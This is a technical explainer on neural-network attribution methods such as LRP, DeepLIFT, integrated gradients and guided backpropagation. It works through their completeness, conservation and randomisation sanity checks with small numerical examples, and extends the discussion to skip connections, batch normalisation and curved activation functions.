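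Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that no map with one number per input can have two attractive properties at once. One is that the map stays the same throughout any region where the network acts as a single linear function. The other is a loose form of completeness, in which it is enough that we can calculate the output from the map and the input. With n inputs, each linear region has n weights and a constant, which makes n + 1 numbers, and the map has room for only n. Two networks can therefore have the same map and different outputs. For example, near (2, 1) the running network computes x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. A network that computed x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 there would have the same gradient, but its output would be 4 higher. (Strictly, the counting argument requires the map to vary continuously with the weights, since a discontinuous code can pack n + 1 numbers into n. No method in use does that.)

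Complete methods lack the first property. The running example network has the same gradient, (1, −2), at (0.6, 0.6) and at (2, 2). With reference (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1.1 and −0.7 at the first point but 2.5 and −3.5 at the second. So x₁ looks more important at the first point and x₂ at the second, although the network responds identically to small changes at both. This happens because the second hidden unit is active along a larger fraction of the straight line from the reference to (2, 2) than of the line to (0.6, 0.6).

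Both properties hold if the network has no biases, and Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) propose building networks that way in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. Gradient × input then equals integrated gradients with a zero reference, as an earlier section explained, so a single gradient calculation gives complete attributions. They wanted attributions fast enough to use during training, for instance to penalise a network for relying on the wrong features. They found that leaving out the biases had surprisingly little effect on accuracy in the two applications they tried.

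This doesn't help explain a network that already has biases. Deleting the bias from the example network changes its output at (2, 1) from 1 to 3 − 3 = 0. The total of 0 that gradient × input gave is correct for the network without the bias, but not for the original.

### Losses from ε

The ε-rule keeps a fraction z/(z + ε) of an active unit's relevance, which is 80% if z = 1 and ε = 0.25. If ten successive layers each keep 80%, about 11% of the relevance (0.8¹⁰) reaches the inputs, and the rest is not assigned to any input or bias.

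The total can fall short of the output by much less than the amount of relevance lost, because losses of positive and negative relevance cancel. A total close to the output therefore doesn't show that ε removed little. In the running network with ε = 0.1, the output passes down 0.909 of its relevance of 1, as 2.727 to the first hidden unit and −1.818 to the second. The first unit then loses about 0.088 of positive relevance and the second about 0.087 of negative relevance, so the total falls only from 0.909 to 0.908.

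### Products of units

Everything so far assumes that units add their inputs. Some networks also multiply units together, as when one unit acts as a gate that controls how much of another gets through. Ancona and colleagues give the example

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

and point out that DeepLIFT is not complete for it. At (3, 2) both factors are 2, so h = 4, and with reference (0, 0) the change to explain is also 4. The Rescale factors are 2/3 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. If we use the ordinary derivative at the multiplication, x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 and x₂ gets 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. Each input gets the whole product, and the total is 8.

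Integrated gradients assigns 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4. Each factor grows from zero along the straight line, so the derivative with respect to the other factor also starts at zero. DeepLIFT instead uses the factors' final values throughout.

Gradient × input double-counts in the same way. It gives 6 to x₁, 4 to x₂ and −2 to the bias, which again total 8. Hesse and colleagues proved a result that explains the factor of two. Suppose multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ. The gradient is then proportional to αᵏ⁻¹ along the line from zero to the input, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so integrated gradients equals gradient × input divided by k. A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, and a product of two such networks has k = 2.

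Halving the relevance at each multiplication restores the total in this example. Dividing the finished map by two would also work here. It would fail in a network where only some paths pass through a multiplication, because no single k fits all of them. Transformers contain such operations, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies two of their components where gradient × input breaks conservation.

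### Skip connections

A skip connection carries a layer's input past a block of layers and adds it to the block's output. Residual networks (ResNets), a common kind of image classifier, contain many skip connections. LRP-0 needs no new rule for them because the two branches are simply added. If the skip branch supplies 5 and the block supplies −4, LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into 5 for the skip branch and −4 for the block.

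Automatic differentiation copies the gradient to both branches of a sum, so a programmer can easily make the mistake of copying relevance too, instead of dividing it. This would double the total at every skip connection. ResNet50 has 16 skip connections, so its total would be 2^16 = 65,536 times too large.

The split into 5 and −4 is correct but has the usual drawback that the two shares nearly cancel. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, instead split the relevance in proportion to absolute size, which gives 5/9 to the skip branch and 4/9 to the block. They also considered giving each branch half, but chose the proportional rule after preliminary experiments. Under both rules the shares add up to 1, but the block gets positive credit even though it lowers the sum.

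Otsuki and colleagues use this split, with the z⁺-rule elsewhere, and report better results than earlier methods on ImageNet and on photographs of birds. Their tests insert or delete pixels in order of importance. Their final step rounds the map to a small number of levels to spread the attribution more evenly. The conservation proof covers only the map before rounding, so the published heatmaps may not add up to the output.

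*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* takes another approach and replaces each skip connection with units that copy its value through the layers it skipped. Every connection then joins consecutive layers, so the standard rules apply.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a layer that keeps a network's values in a convenient range during training. It subtracts an average, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training all four numbers are fixed, so the layer computes

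s(z − μ) + c

where μ is the average, c is the shift, and s is the learned scale divided by the standard deviation. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the hidden biases these averages create are often much larger than a network's explicit biases. This makes gradient × input especially incomplete in such networks.

Otsuki and colleagues pass relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, as through a ReLU. This preserves the total but can badly distort each input's share. Suppose a unit's terms are 3 and −1, and batch normalisation has an average of −4, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. It turns their sum, 2, into 6. If the relevance is also 6 and passes through unchanged, LRP-0 gives the two inputs 9 and −3. If we instead treat subtracting the average as adding a bias of 4, the inputs get 3 and −1, and the bias gets 4.

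The signs can even reverse. With terms of 1 and −3 and an average of −8, the layer's output is again 6, but passing the relevance through unchanged gives the inputs −3 and 9. The first input gets a negative share even though it raised the output. This can't happen under the z⁺-rule that Otsuki and colleagues use, but that rule still doesn't account for how much of the 6 came from the average.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, remove the batch normalisation layer before computing attributions. When batch normalisation follows a linear layer with weights w and bias b, as in most image classifiers, one linear layer with weights sw and bias s(b − μ) + c can replace both. The network still computes the same function, and LRP now handles an ordinary bias instead of a batch normalisation layer.

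DenseNet, another image classifier, puts a ReLU between the batch normalisation and the next linear layer, so the two can't merge directly. Pahde and colleagues swap the order of the batch normalisation and the ReLU. They replace the ReLU with a function that leaves its input z unchanged if the normalised value is positive, and otherwise returns μ − c/s, the value that normalises to zero. The condition printed in the paper has a sign error for negative s. The batch normalisation then comes directly before the linear layer and merges with it.

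After this swap, a silent unit that used to output 0 usually outputs some other constant, which the new bias cancels in the next layer. Under LRP-0, the unit can therefore receive relevance that it didn't receive before, while the bias receives the opposite amount, so the total stays the same.

Pahde and colleagues tested the merging on four image classifiers and on a network that answers questions about pictures. The merging generally improved the explanations, but how much depended on which quality they measured.

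### Explaining a difference between two outputs

People can explain why a classifier preferred one class to another by subtracting the two classes' attribution maps or by attributing the difference between their scores. These approaches give the same result only if the method is additive across outputs, which completeness doesn't guarantee.

Suppose the scores are the two hidden units of the running network, a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (2, 1), a is 3 and b is 2.

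| What we explain | LRP-0: x₁, x₂, bias | z⁺: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4, −1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| b | 2, 1, −1 | 4/3, 2/3 |
| Map of a minus map of b | 2, −2, 1 | 5/3, −2/3 |
| a − b directly | 2, −2, 1 | 1, 0 |

All the z⁺ totals are correct, but x₂ counts against a relative to b if we subtract b's map from a's, and contributes nothing if we explain a − b directly. This happens because z⁺ drops b as a negative term in the last step of the network, so nothing is propagated through b to its inputs. Sarpong and Commey say LRP is additive across outputs without conditions, which is true of LRP-0 but not of z⁺.

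A simple fix is to use LRP-0 for the final linear layer and keep z⁺ below it. Each hidden unit's starting relevance is then its value times its output weight, so subtracting two outputs subtracts their starting relevances. The lower layers divide the relevance they receive in proportions that don't depend on the output being explained, so both routes now give 5/3 and −2/3. This consistency is a stronger reason to use a signed rule in the last layer than the appearance of the heatmap.

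*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* uses "additivity" in yet another sense, to mean that the relevance of a group of paths through a network is the sum of the relevances of the individual paths. Under LRP-0, the five paths in the running example have relevances of 4, −1, −2, −1 and 1. The group totals add up to 1 whether we group the paths by input or by hidden unit. The z⁺-rule also has this property, so the property doesn't prevent the disagreement in the table.

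### Credit for an input with no effect

If the input differs from the reference in only one component, and the method gives nothing to unchanged components, completeness requires that the changed component get the entire change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues' first axiom is weaker, requiring only that this component's attribution not be zero if the output changes. Gradient × input violates even this axiom on the saturated example.

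With two or more changed inputs, completeness allows almost anything. Consider

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

If both inputs are positive, the ReLUs change nothing and the output is x₁. At (1, 1) the hidden units are 2 and 1, and the output is 1.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Proportional absolute-value rule | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every row adds up to 1. The z⁺-rule sends all the relevance to the first hidden unit, which divides it equally between its two inputs. The second unit serves only to subtract x₂ back out, and the z⁺-rule gives it no relevance. The absolute-value rule does worse because it counts the subtraction toward x₂'s relevance.

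One might object that x₂ does affect this function when it is negative. We can remove that objection by adding two more units:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, this equals x₁ for every input. At (1, 1) the two new units output zero and get no relevance, so the attributions in the table don't change. In the three lower rows, x₂ therefore gets credit even though it can never change the output. This violates the requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b).

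A trained network is unlikely to contain such an exact cancellation, but partial cancellations are common. Whenever one unit's output mixes a useful signal with an irrelevant one and another unit subtracts the irrelevant one, a rule that ignores the subtraction still assigns credit to the irrelevant signal.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The four-unit network above computes the same function as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which doesn't contain x₂. For this two-unit network, z⁺ assigns the whole attribution to x₁. z⁺ therefore breaks implementation invariance, which the section on DeepLIFT introduced.

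Sundararajan and colleagues justify this requirement by arguing that attribution assigns credit for an output, and that credit is defined without reference to how the network is built. They also worry that, in practice, if an architecture has more freedom than it needs, training from different starting weights can lead to different final weights that compute the same function. It would be odd for the explanation to depend on the starting weights.

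They object to both DeepLIFT and LRP. An earlier section showed that their example catches DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which gives different attributions for these two equal functions:

A = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Whether LRP gives the same attributions in networks A and B depends on how it treats the bias. At (3, 1), LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator assigns 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias in both networks. Without the bias in the denominator, it assigns 3/2 to x₁ and −1/2 to x₂ in A, but 2 and −1 in B.

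LRP-0 passes because on a ReLU network it equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function. The biases together receive the rest of the output, so their total also depends only on the function. The way the network is built can affect only how that total is divided among individual biases. The objection is therefore correct for Rescale, z⁺ and LRP without biases, but not for LRP-0 as most of the theory defines it.

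The requirement seems right for heatmaps over inputs, which are usually meant to show how the inputs affected the output. Merging a batch normalisation layer into its neighbour changes nothing that anyone would call the network's reasoning, yet it changes the heatmaps that many rules produce. One can still reasonably reject the requirement for other purposes. Pahde and colleagues note that rule-based methods describe how messages pass through a network, which by design depends on its structure. Someone who wants to know which hidden units a network used should expect different answers for different networks.

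Even together with completeness, it doesn't determine the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman that only path methods, or averages of them, always satisfy completeness, additivity across outputs, implementation invariance and Sensitivity(b). A path method adds up the gradient along some path from the reference to the input, and the attributions can depend on the path. In the running network with reference (0, 0), the two orders of arrival in the first section gave x₁ either 3 or 1, and other paths along which neither input falls give it every value in between. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but averages such as the Shapley value also do.

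### Using the total to test code

Comparing the sum of the contributions with its expected value is a good test of whether a program works as intended. For LRP, the expected value is the output, provided the sum includes the biases. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, it is the change in output from the reference. Gradient × input without biases has no correct total on most networks, so a mismatch there is not a bug.

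The test works best with ε set to zero or a tiny value, so that absorbed relevance doesn't hide a mistake. Checking the total after every layer is more useful than checking it only at the inputs, because the first layer where it changes is the one with the problem. A doubled total suggests a skip connection or a product.

Small discrepancies in the total may be rounding errors. 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, so if individual relevances are a million times larger than their total, only about one digit of the total is reliable. The tolerance should therefore depend on the sizes of the individual relevances. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding is the cause.

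The test misses any mistake that moves credit from one input to another. Leaving the bias out of LRP's denominator is a common example. In the running network, this changes the inputs' shares from 2 and −2 to 8/3 and −5/3, which total 1. Hobson's unit with a bias of 5, from the section on LRP, also passes, although its inputs' shares are about 500 times too large. For LRP-0 on a ReLU network, comparing each input's attribution with gradient × input catches both errors.

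Checking the total also doesn't help in choosing a method. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for methods designed to be complete. Dividing the output equally among all the pixels would pass it too, yet would give the same flat map whatever the network had learned. Real methods can have a milder version of this fault. *When Explanations Lie* reports that LRP and Excitation Backprop, which both conserve relevance, failed a test of whether their maps depend on the network's weights, while DeepLIFT passed.

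## Do the maps still depend on what the network has learned?

With several popular methods, the maps depend on only part of what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule produce clear maps that reflect the image and the network's early layers, but these maps hardly change when the last layers are given random weights or a different class is chosen. This is mainly because both methods discard negative signals during the backward pass. The gradient, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT keep negative signals and don't have this problem.

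### Clipping the backward signal

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) explains that the ordinary gradient passes the backward signal through a ReLU if the unit's pre-activation was positive and blocks it otherwise. The signal's sign doesn't affect whether it passes, but two methods for visualising image classifiers do use that sign.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. They ran the layers in reverse, from that unit down to the pixels. A ReLU's output is never negative, and they reasoned that its reconstruction shouldn't be either, so they applied a ReLU to the backward signal at every layer and ignored the pre-activation. At max-pooling layers, they sent the signal back to the position that had held the largest value.

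In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without max-pooling and found that deconvolution gave no recognisable images from its higher layers. Their solution, guided backpropagation, passes the signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. This gave much sharper images, though they noted that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

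In the running example, the output sends a signal of 1 back to the first hidden unit and −1 to the second. The table shows the results after multiplying by the input.

| Method | Signal passes if | At (2, 1), where y = 1 | At (1, 3), where y = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit is active | 2, −2 | −1, −3 |
| Deconvolution | the signal is positive | 4, −1 | 2, −3 |
| Guided backpropagation | both | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

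At (2, 1), both clipped methods drop the second unit. The remaining attributions, 4 and −1, add up to the first unit's value of 3 rather than the output of 1. At (1, 3), guided backpropagation blocks the first unit because it is inactive and the second because its signal is negative, so the map is empty even though the output is −3. Deconvolution sends its whole signal through the inactive unit.

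Clipping also removes some of the weights from the calculation. If the second unit's output weight changes from −1 to −100, the output at (2, 1) falls from 1 to −197, but the guided map stays the same. If the first unit's output weight changes from 1 to 5, every number in the map is multiplied by five, but rescaling the map for display removes this difference.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces trained weights with random ones, usually starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains a new copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. If a map looks the same for this network as for the one trained on the true labels, it can't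 be explaining the relation between images and labels.

They applied the tests to the classifier Inception v3 and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit's strokes.

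The result for guided backpropagation was somewhat exaggerated. *When Explanations Lie* confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. With correct code, the maps do change then, but they still don't change when only the last layer is random.

After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, the bird in the photograph was still visible in the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps remained substantial, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's outline remains even when the gradient changes. Most of the information about the network is in the signs, which a heatmap of absolute values discards.

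### Why clipped signals resemble the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. A unit fires when its filter, the list of weights it applies to a small patch of the image, has a positive dot product with that patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that fired, each multiplied by a positive number. The sum therefore also has a positive dot product with the patch, so it is partly aligned with the patch whatever the weights above the convolutional layer are.

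For example, of the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two fire on the patch (1, 0). If both receive a backward signal of 1, they add up to (2, 0), which is twice the patch. If the signals are 1 and −1, the ordinary gradient gives (0, 2), which is orthogonal to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and gives (1, 1), which still points partly in the patch's direction.

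With many random filters, the parts that don't match the patch cancel, and Nie and colleagues proved that the guided map approaches the input image. The gradient of the same network approaches random noise. They estimate that a layer needs at most about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, to keep the error below 0.1. Small filters matter a great deal. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reconstructed a 64 × 64 image less accurately than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

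Deconvolution gives noise in this simple network because it includes the filters that didn't fire. Max-pooling changes this by sending the signal back only to the largest value in each pooling window. That value nearly always belongs to an active unit, so the effect is much the same as checking whether the pre-activation is positive.

The proof assumes random weights, and for trained networks Nie and colleagues rely on approximations and experiments. In a trained network, the reconstruction is only partial because the convolutional filters respond to some patterns and ignore others, such as plain background. In VGG-16, the guided map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided and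 deconvolution maps barely changed.

### Products of non-negative matrices

The z⁺-rule passes its signal through the ReLU without clipping it, but gives every negative term a share of zero and every remaining term a positive share. The shares for one layer form a matrix, with one column for each unit that passes relevance down. The backward pass starts with a vector that specifies the output to explain and multiplies it by each layer's matrix in turn.

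*When Explanations Lie* proves that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column c. Such a matrix has the form

C = cγᵀ

where γ is another vector. If v is the starting vector, then Cv = c(γᵀv), and the bracket is just a number. The choice of output can therefore change the size of the map or reverse its sign, but the pattern is always c.

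Each column of the longer product is a non-negative mixture of the previous columns, so it lies between them, and the columns move closer together with every multiplication. The theorem requires the matrices to converge, and it excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they share no non-zero row, which happens when two units draw on separate units in the layer below.

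Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The table shows where a relevance of 1 ends up.

| Layers | Starting at the first output | Starting at the second output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.450, 0.550 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.563, 0.438 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.602, 0.398 | 0.598, 0.402 | 0.004 |

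The difference halves at each layer. After eight layers it is under 0.4% of the relevance, and both maps are close to (0.6, 0.4).

With signed shares, the difference between the two maps can grow. For example, with columns (2, −1) and (−0.5, 1.5), which also each add up to 1, it grows by a factor of 2.5 at each layer and is about 1,500 times larger after eight layers. So the negative shares that make LRP-0 noisy also allow its maps to differ depending on which output is being explained.

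The theorem also covers the proportional absolute-value rule. This rule counts the size of negative terms but discards their signs, so all its shares are non-negative.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with random non-negative matrices of roughly VGG-16's dimensions, the columns became indistinguishable at machine precision after seven multiplications. Convergence across a whole image is slower in convolutional layers because they mix little information between distant parts of the image.

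### Measuring the convergence

To measure this in trained networks, *When Explanations Lie* replaces the relevance at an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers and propagates each set down. If the cosine similarity of the two results reaches 1, they point in the same direction, and the map no longer depends on the relevance it started from. The test used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

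Every modified rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT converged to a similarity of at least 0.99 in the main tests, though the αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 gave noisier maps and converged less strongly on VGG-16. The methods that converged included guided backpropagation, deconvolution, the z⁺-rule and the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The theorem doesn't cover this last rule because some of its shares are negative. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was within a millionth of 1.

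A more direct test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. It uses SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between about 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

DeepLIFT avoids convergence because its Linear rule keeps positive and negative contributions in separate streams but lets a negative weight move credit from one to the other. To test this explanation, the study altered DeepLIFT to use only positive weights in the positive stream and only negative weights in the negative one. Each stream then became a chain of non-negative products (two negative weights multiply to a positive one), and the altered method converged, as the theorem predicts.

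How much this matters depends on the application. Most photographs in the standard datasets show one main object, so a map of that object looks right whichever class is being explained. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, local signs of damage may be enough for a useful map, since the scan contains little evidence for another diagnosis. A z⁺ map is much less suitable for explaining why a network chose "cat" over "dog" for a picture that shows both.

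### Contrastive starts and mixed rules

One remedy is to subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Contrastive LRP does this with z⁺ maps, after scaling each to the same total. In the eight-layer example, the subtraction leaves the difference of 0.004, and rescaling makes it visible. The resulting map depends on the class, but it consists only of the small differences that remain after the backward pass. In a deeper network, those could be rounding errors.

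Contrastive Excitation Backprop puts the subtraction into the rule for the final layer instead. This also makes the maps more class-specific, but adding more fully connected layers below would make the maps for different classes alike again. absLRP's contrastive start has the same limitation, because its shares below the output are all non-negative.

The other remedy is the mixture of rules described earlier, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and z⁺ or another αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. *When Explanations Lie* reports that on VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomising the weights mainly changed how strongly each region stood out in these maps.

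The combination helped less on ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, so every position starts with the same signal. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few successive 3 × 3 filters cover nearly the whole image. The relevance then converges across the whole map, much as it would in fully connected layers.

### What a randomisation test can show

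Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using randomisation tests to rank methods. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the important patches better than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients, but did worse on the randomisation test.

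Noise does well on randomisation tests. SSIM depends partly on whether two maps rise and fall together, and two unrelated patterns of noise don't. A method that drew random pixels and ignored the network would therefore get an excellent score. The gradient of a deep ReLU network behaves somewhat like noise, which may explain part of its good score.

Another reason is that a randomised network keeps part of the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain lake surface, the lake can't affect the output whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, much of the signal also bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps hardly changed either, as they should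 if the network's behaviour hardly changed.

Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights has two groups of inputs, equal in number, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. If the larger values raise the unit's activation, Binder and colleagues' formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the smaller values raise it more. The same regions of the image can therefore dominate the map whatever the weights in the upper layers are.

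Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should only establish whether randomisation changes a map at all, and that a larger change doesn't mean a better method. Their argument is convincing, and it bears on current practice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the test to a new image classifier and treats low similarity as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions. If Binder and colleagues are right, the result shows only that the map depends on the weights.

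But the argument doesn't exempt z⁺ from the rank-one theorem. The comparison between classes keeps the trained network fixed and changes only the class being explained, and a method that gives nearly the same map for every class fails this test however one scores noise. The good results on patch removal are consistent with this. If a photograph contains one main object, a map that highlights the object will find patches that matter, even if the method would highlight the same patches for any other class.

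The task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that combine two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This fits Nie and colleagues' account, since a network trained on shapes has different convolutional filters from one trained on digits. Guided backpropagation can show what those filters have learned to detect without showing how the last layers use it.

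### Alignment with the input

Nie and colleagues' proof covers guided backpropagation but not LRP, and the rank-one theorem covers z⁺ but not guided backpropagation. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for both. They measure how closely a map R points in the same direction as the input x:

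α(R, x) = ⟨R, x⟩ / (‖R‖ ‖x‖)

Alignment here is the cosine similarity between the map and the image, with R taken before any final multiplication by the input. In the running example network, at input (2, 1), the gradient is (1, −2) and its alignment with the input is 0. Guided backpropagation gives (2, −1), with an alignment of 0.6. The z⁺-rule, which keeps only positive weights, gives (2, 0) up to scale, with an alignment of 0.89.

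Zheng and colleagues define a negative filtering rule as one that increases the dot product between the backward signal and the activations below by dropping terms from the gradient calculation. They show that guided backpropagation and z⁺ are both such rules. Their first theorem extends Nie and colleagues' result to these rules and to any random weights that favour no direction. The second states that if a layer's weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, a signal that matches the layer's activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as a random signal does. Alignment in one layer therefore helps alignment in the next, even when the upper layers have random weights.

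In VGG-16, alignment rose steadily as more layers used the filtering rules, starting from the top. It was higher with random weights than with trained ones. The trained network's maps lost the leaves and branches behind a bird.

Zheng and colleagues also claim that their theory predicts some results better than the earlier ones. When they deleted most of the upper weights instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content, but they take the rank-one theorem to predict no change. However, deleting weights produces columns of zeros and columns with nothing in common, which are the cases the theorem excludes. In another test, they started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% that weren't zero. For the higher layers, both gave much the same map. This suggests that large activations aren't the whole explanation, but the rank-one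 theorem would also predict this result for z⁺.

They suggest reading these maps as the information a network uses, not as scores of how much each pixel contributed. This describes a guided map better than "attribution" does, but it still overstates what the map shows, because a network with random weights gives a map of nearly the whole image although it has learned nothing about which parts are useful.

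Later work has tried to get clear maps without discarding negative signals. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, leaves the forward pass unchanged and replaces the ReLU's slope of 0 or 1 in the backward pass with a number between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of weakly activated units. This number depends on the forward pass, not on the sign of the backward signal, so negative signals still get through and the rank-one theorem doesn't apply. On ResNet-50 and two other classifiers, small changes to an image in the direction of these modified gradients quickly produced recognisable features of whichever class Satkiewicz chose.

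Satkiewicz's explanation is that the pattern of active and inactive units largely settles during training, and that the softer slopes recover this stable pattern. If so, the maps would be close to the gradient of a simpler model that mostly determines the network's decision. Satkiewicz calls the theory preliminary and partly speculative, and cites the maps' striking appearance as evidence for it, although guided backpropagation's maps were also striking.

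## Do these rules work for other activations and for transformers?

LRP's basic rule also works for any activation function that outputs zero when its input is zero, but on curved functions it no longer gives the same attributions as gradient × input. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also multiply units together and divide by the size of their activations, so they need extra rules. With those rules, LRP does much better than gradient × input in tests on language models, though no version of LRP does best in every test.

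### What is special about the ReLU

At an activation function f, LRP-0 multiplies the backward factor by f(z)/z and the gradient calculation multiplies by the slope f′(z). The two are equal at every z only if

z f′(z) = f(z)

and the only solutions are straight lines through zero. The line can have one slope for positive z and another for negative z. The equivalence therefore covers the ReLU, the leaky ReLU (which has a small slope below zero) and the absolute value, but no curved function.

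Most language models use curved activation functions. The SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid σ(z), so its ratio f(z)/z is σ(z), and its slope is σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table also includes the sigmoid and the softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smoothed ReLU.

| Function | f(z)/z at 1 | Slope at 1 | f(z)/z at −1 | Slope at −1 |
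|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SiLU | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| GELU | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.20 |
| Softplus | 1.31 | 0.73 | −0.31 | 0.27 |

At z = −1, the SiLU's ratio of output to input is almost four times its gradient, and the GELU's ratio and gradient have opposite signs. The GELU's output is slightly below zero for negative z, and at −1 a small increase in z lowers it further.

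If we replace the running network's ReLUs with SiLUs, the two methods separate (the figures are rounded):

| Input and output | Method | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), y = 1.10 | LRP-0 | 2.05 | −1.83 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| | Gradient × input | 2.17 | −2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| (1, 3), y = −3.13 | LRP-0 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.95 | −3.13 |
| | Gradient × input | −0.94 | −3.48 | 1.09 | −3.34 |

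LRP-0 relevances still sum to the output, because LRP-0 passes relevance through the activation unchanged. Gradient × input attributions do not, even with the bias included. The difference is larger at (1, 3), where the first hidden unit has a pre-activation of −1. That unit output 0 with a ReLU, but with a SiLU it outputs −0.27 and passes relevance back.

The sigmoid and the softplus cause a worse problem because they output 0.5 and about 0.69 at zero. The magnitude of f(z)/z therefore grows without limit as z approaches zero, and the ratio is negative whenever z is negative. Suppose a sigmoid unit has the terms 1 and −0.99, so z is 0.01 and the output is about 0.5025. If the unit's relevance equals its output, LRP-0 assigns the terms relevances of about 50.25 and −49.75, although together they raised the output by only about 0.0025 from its value at zero.

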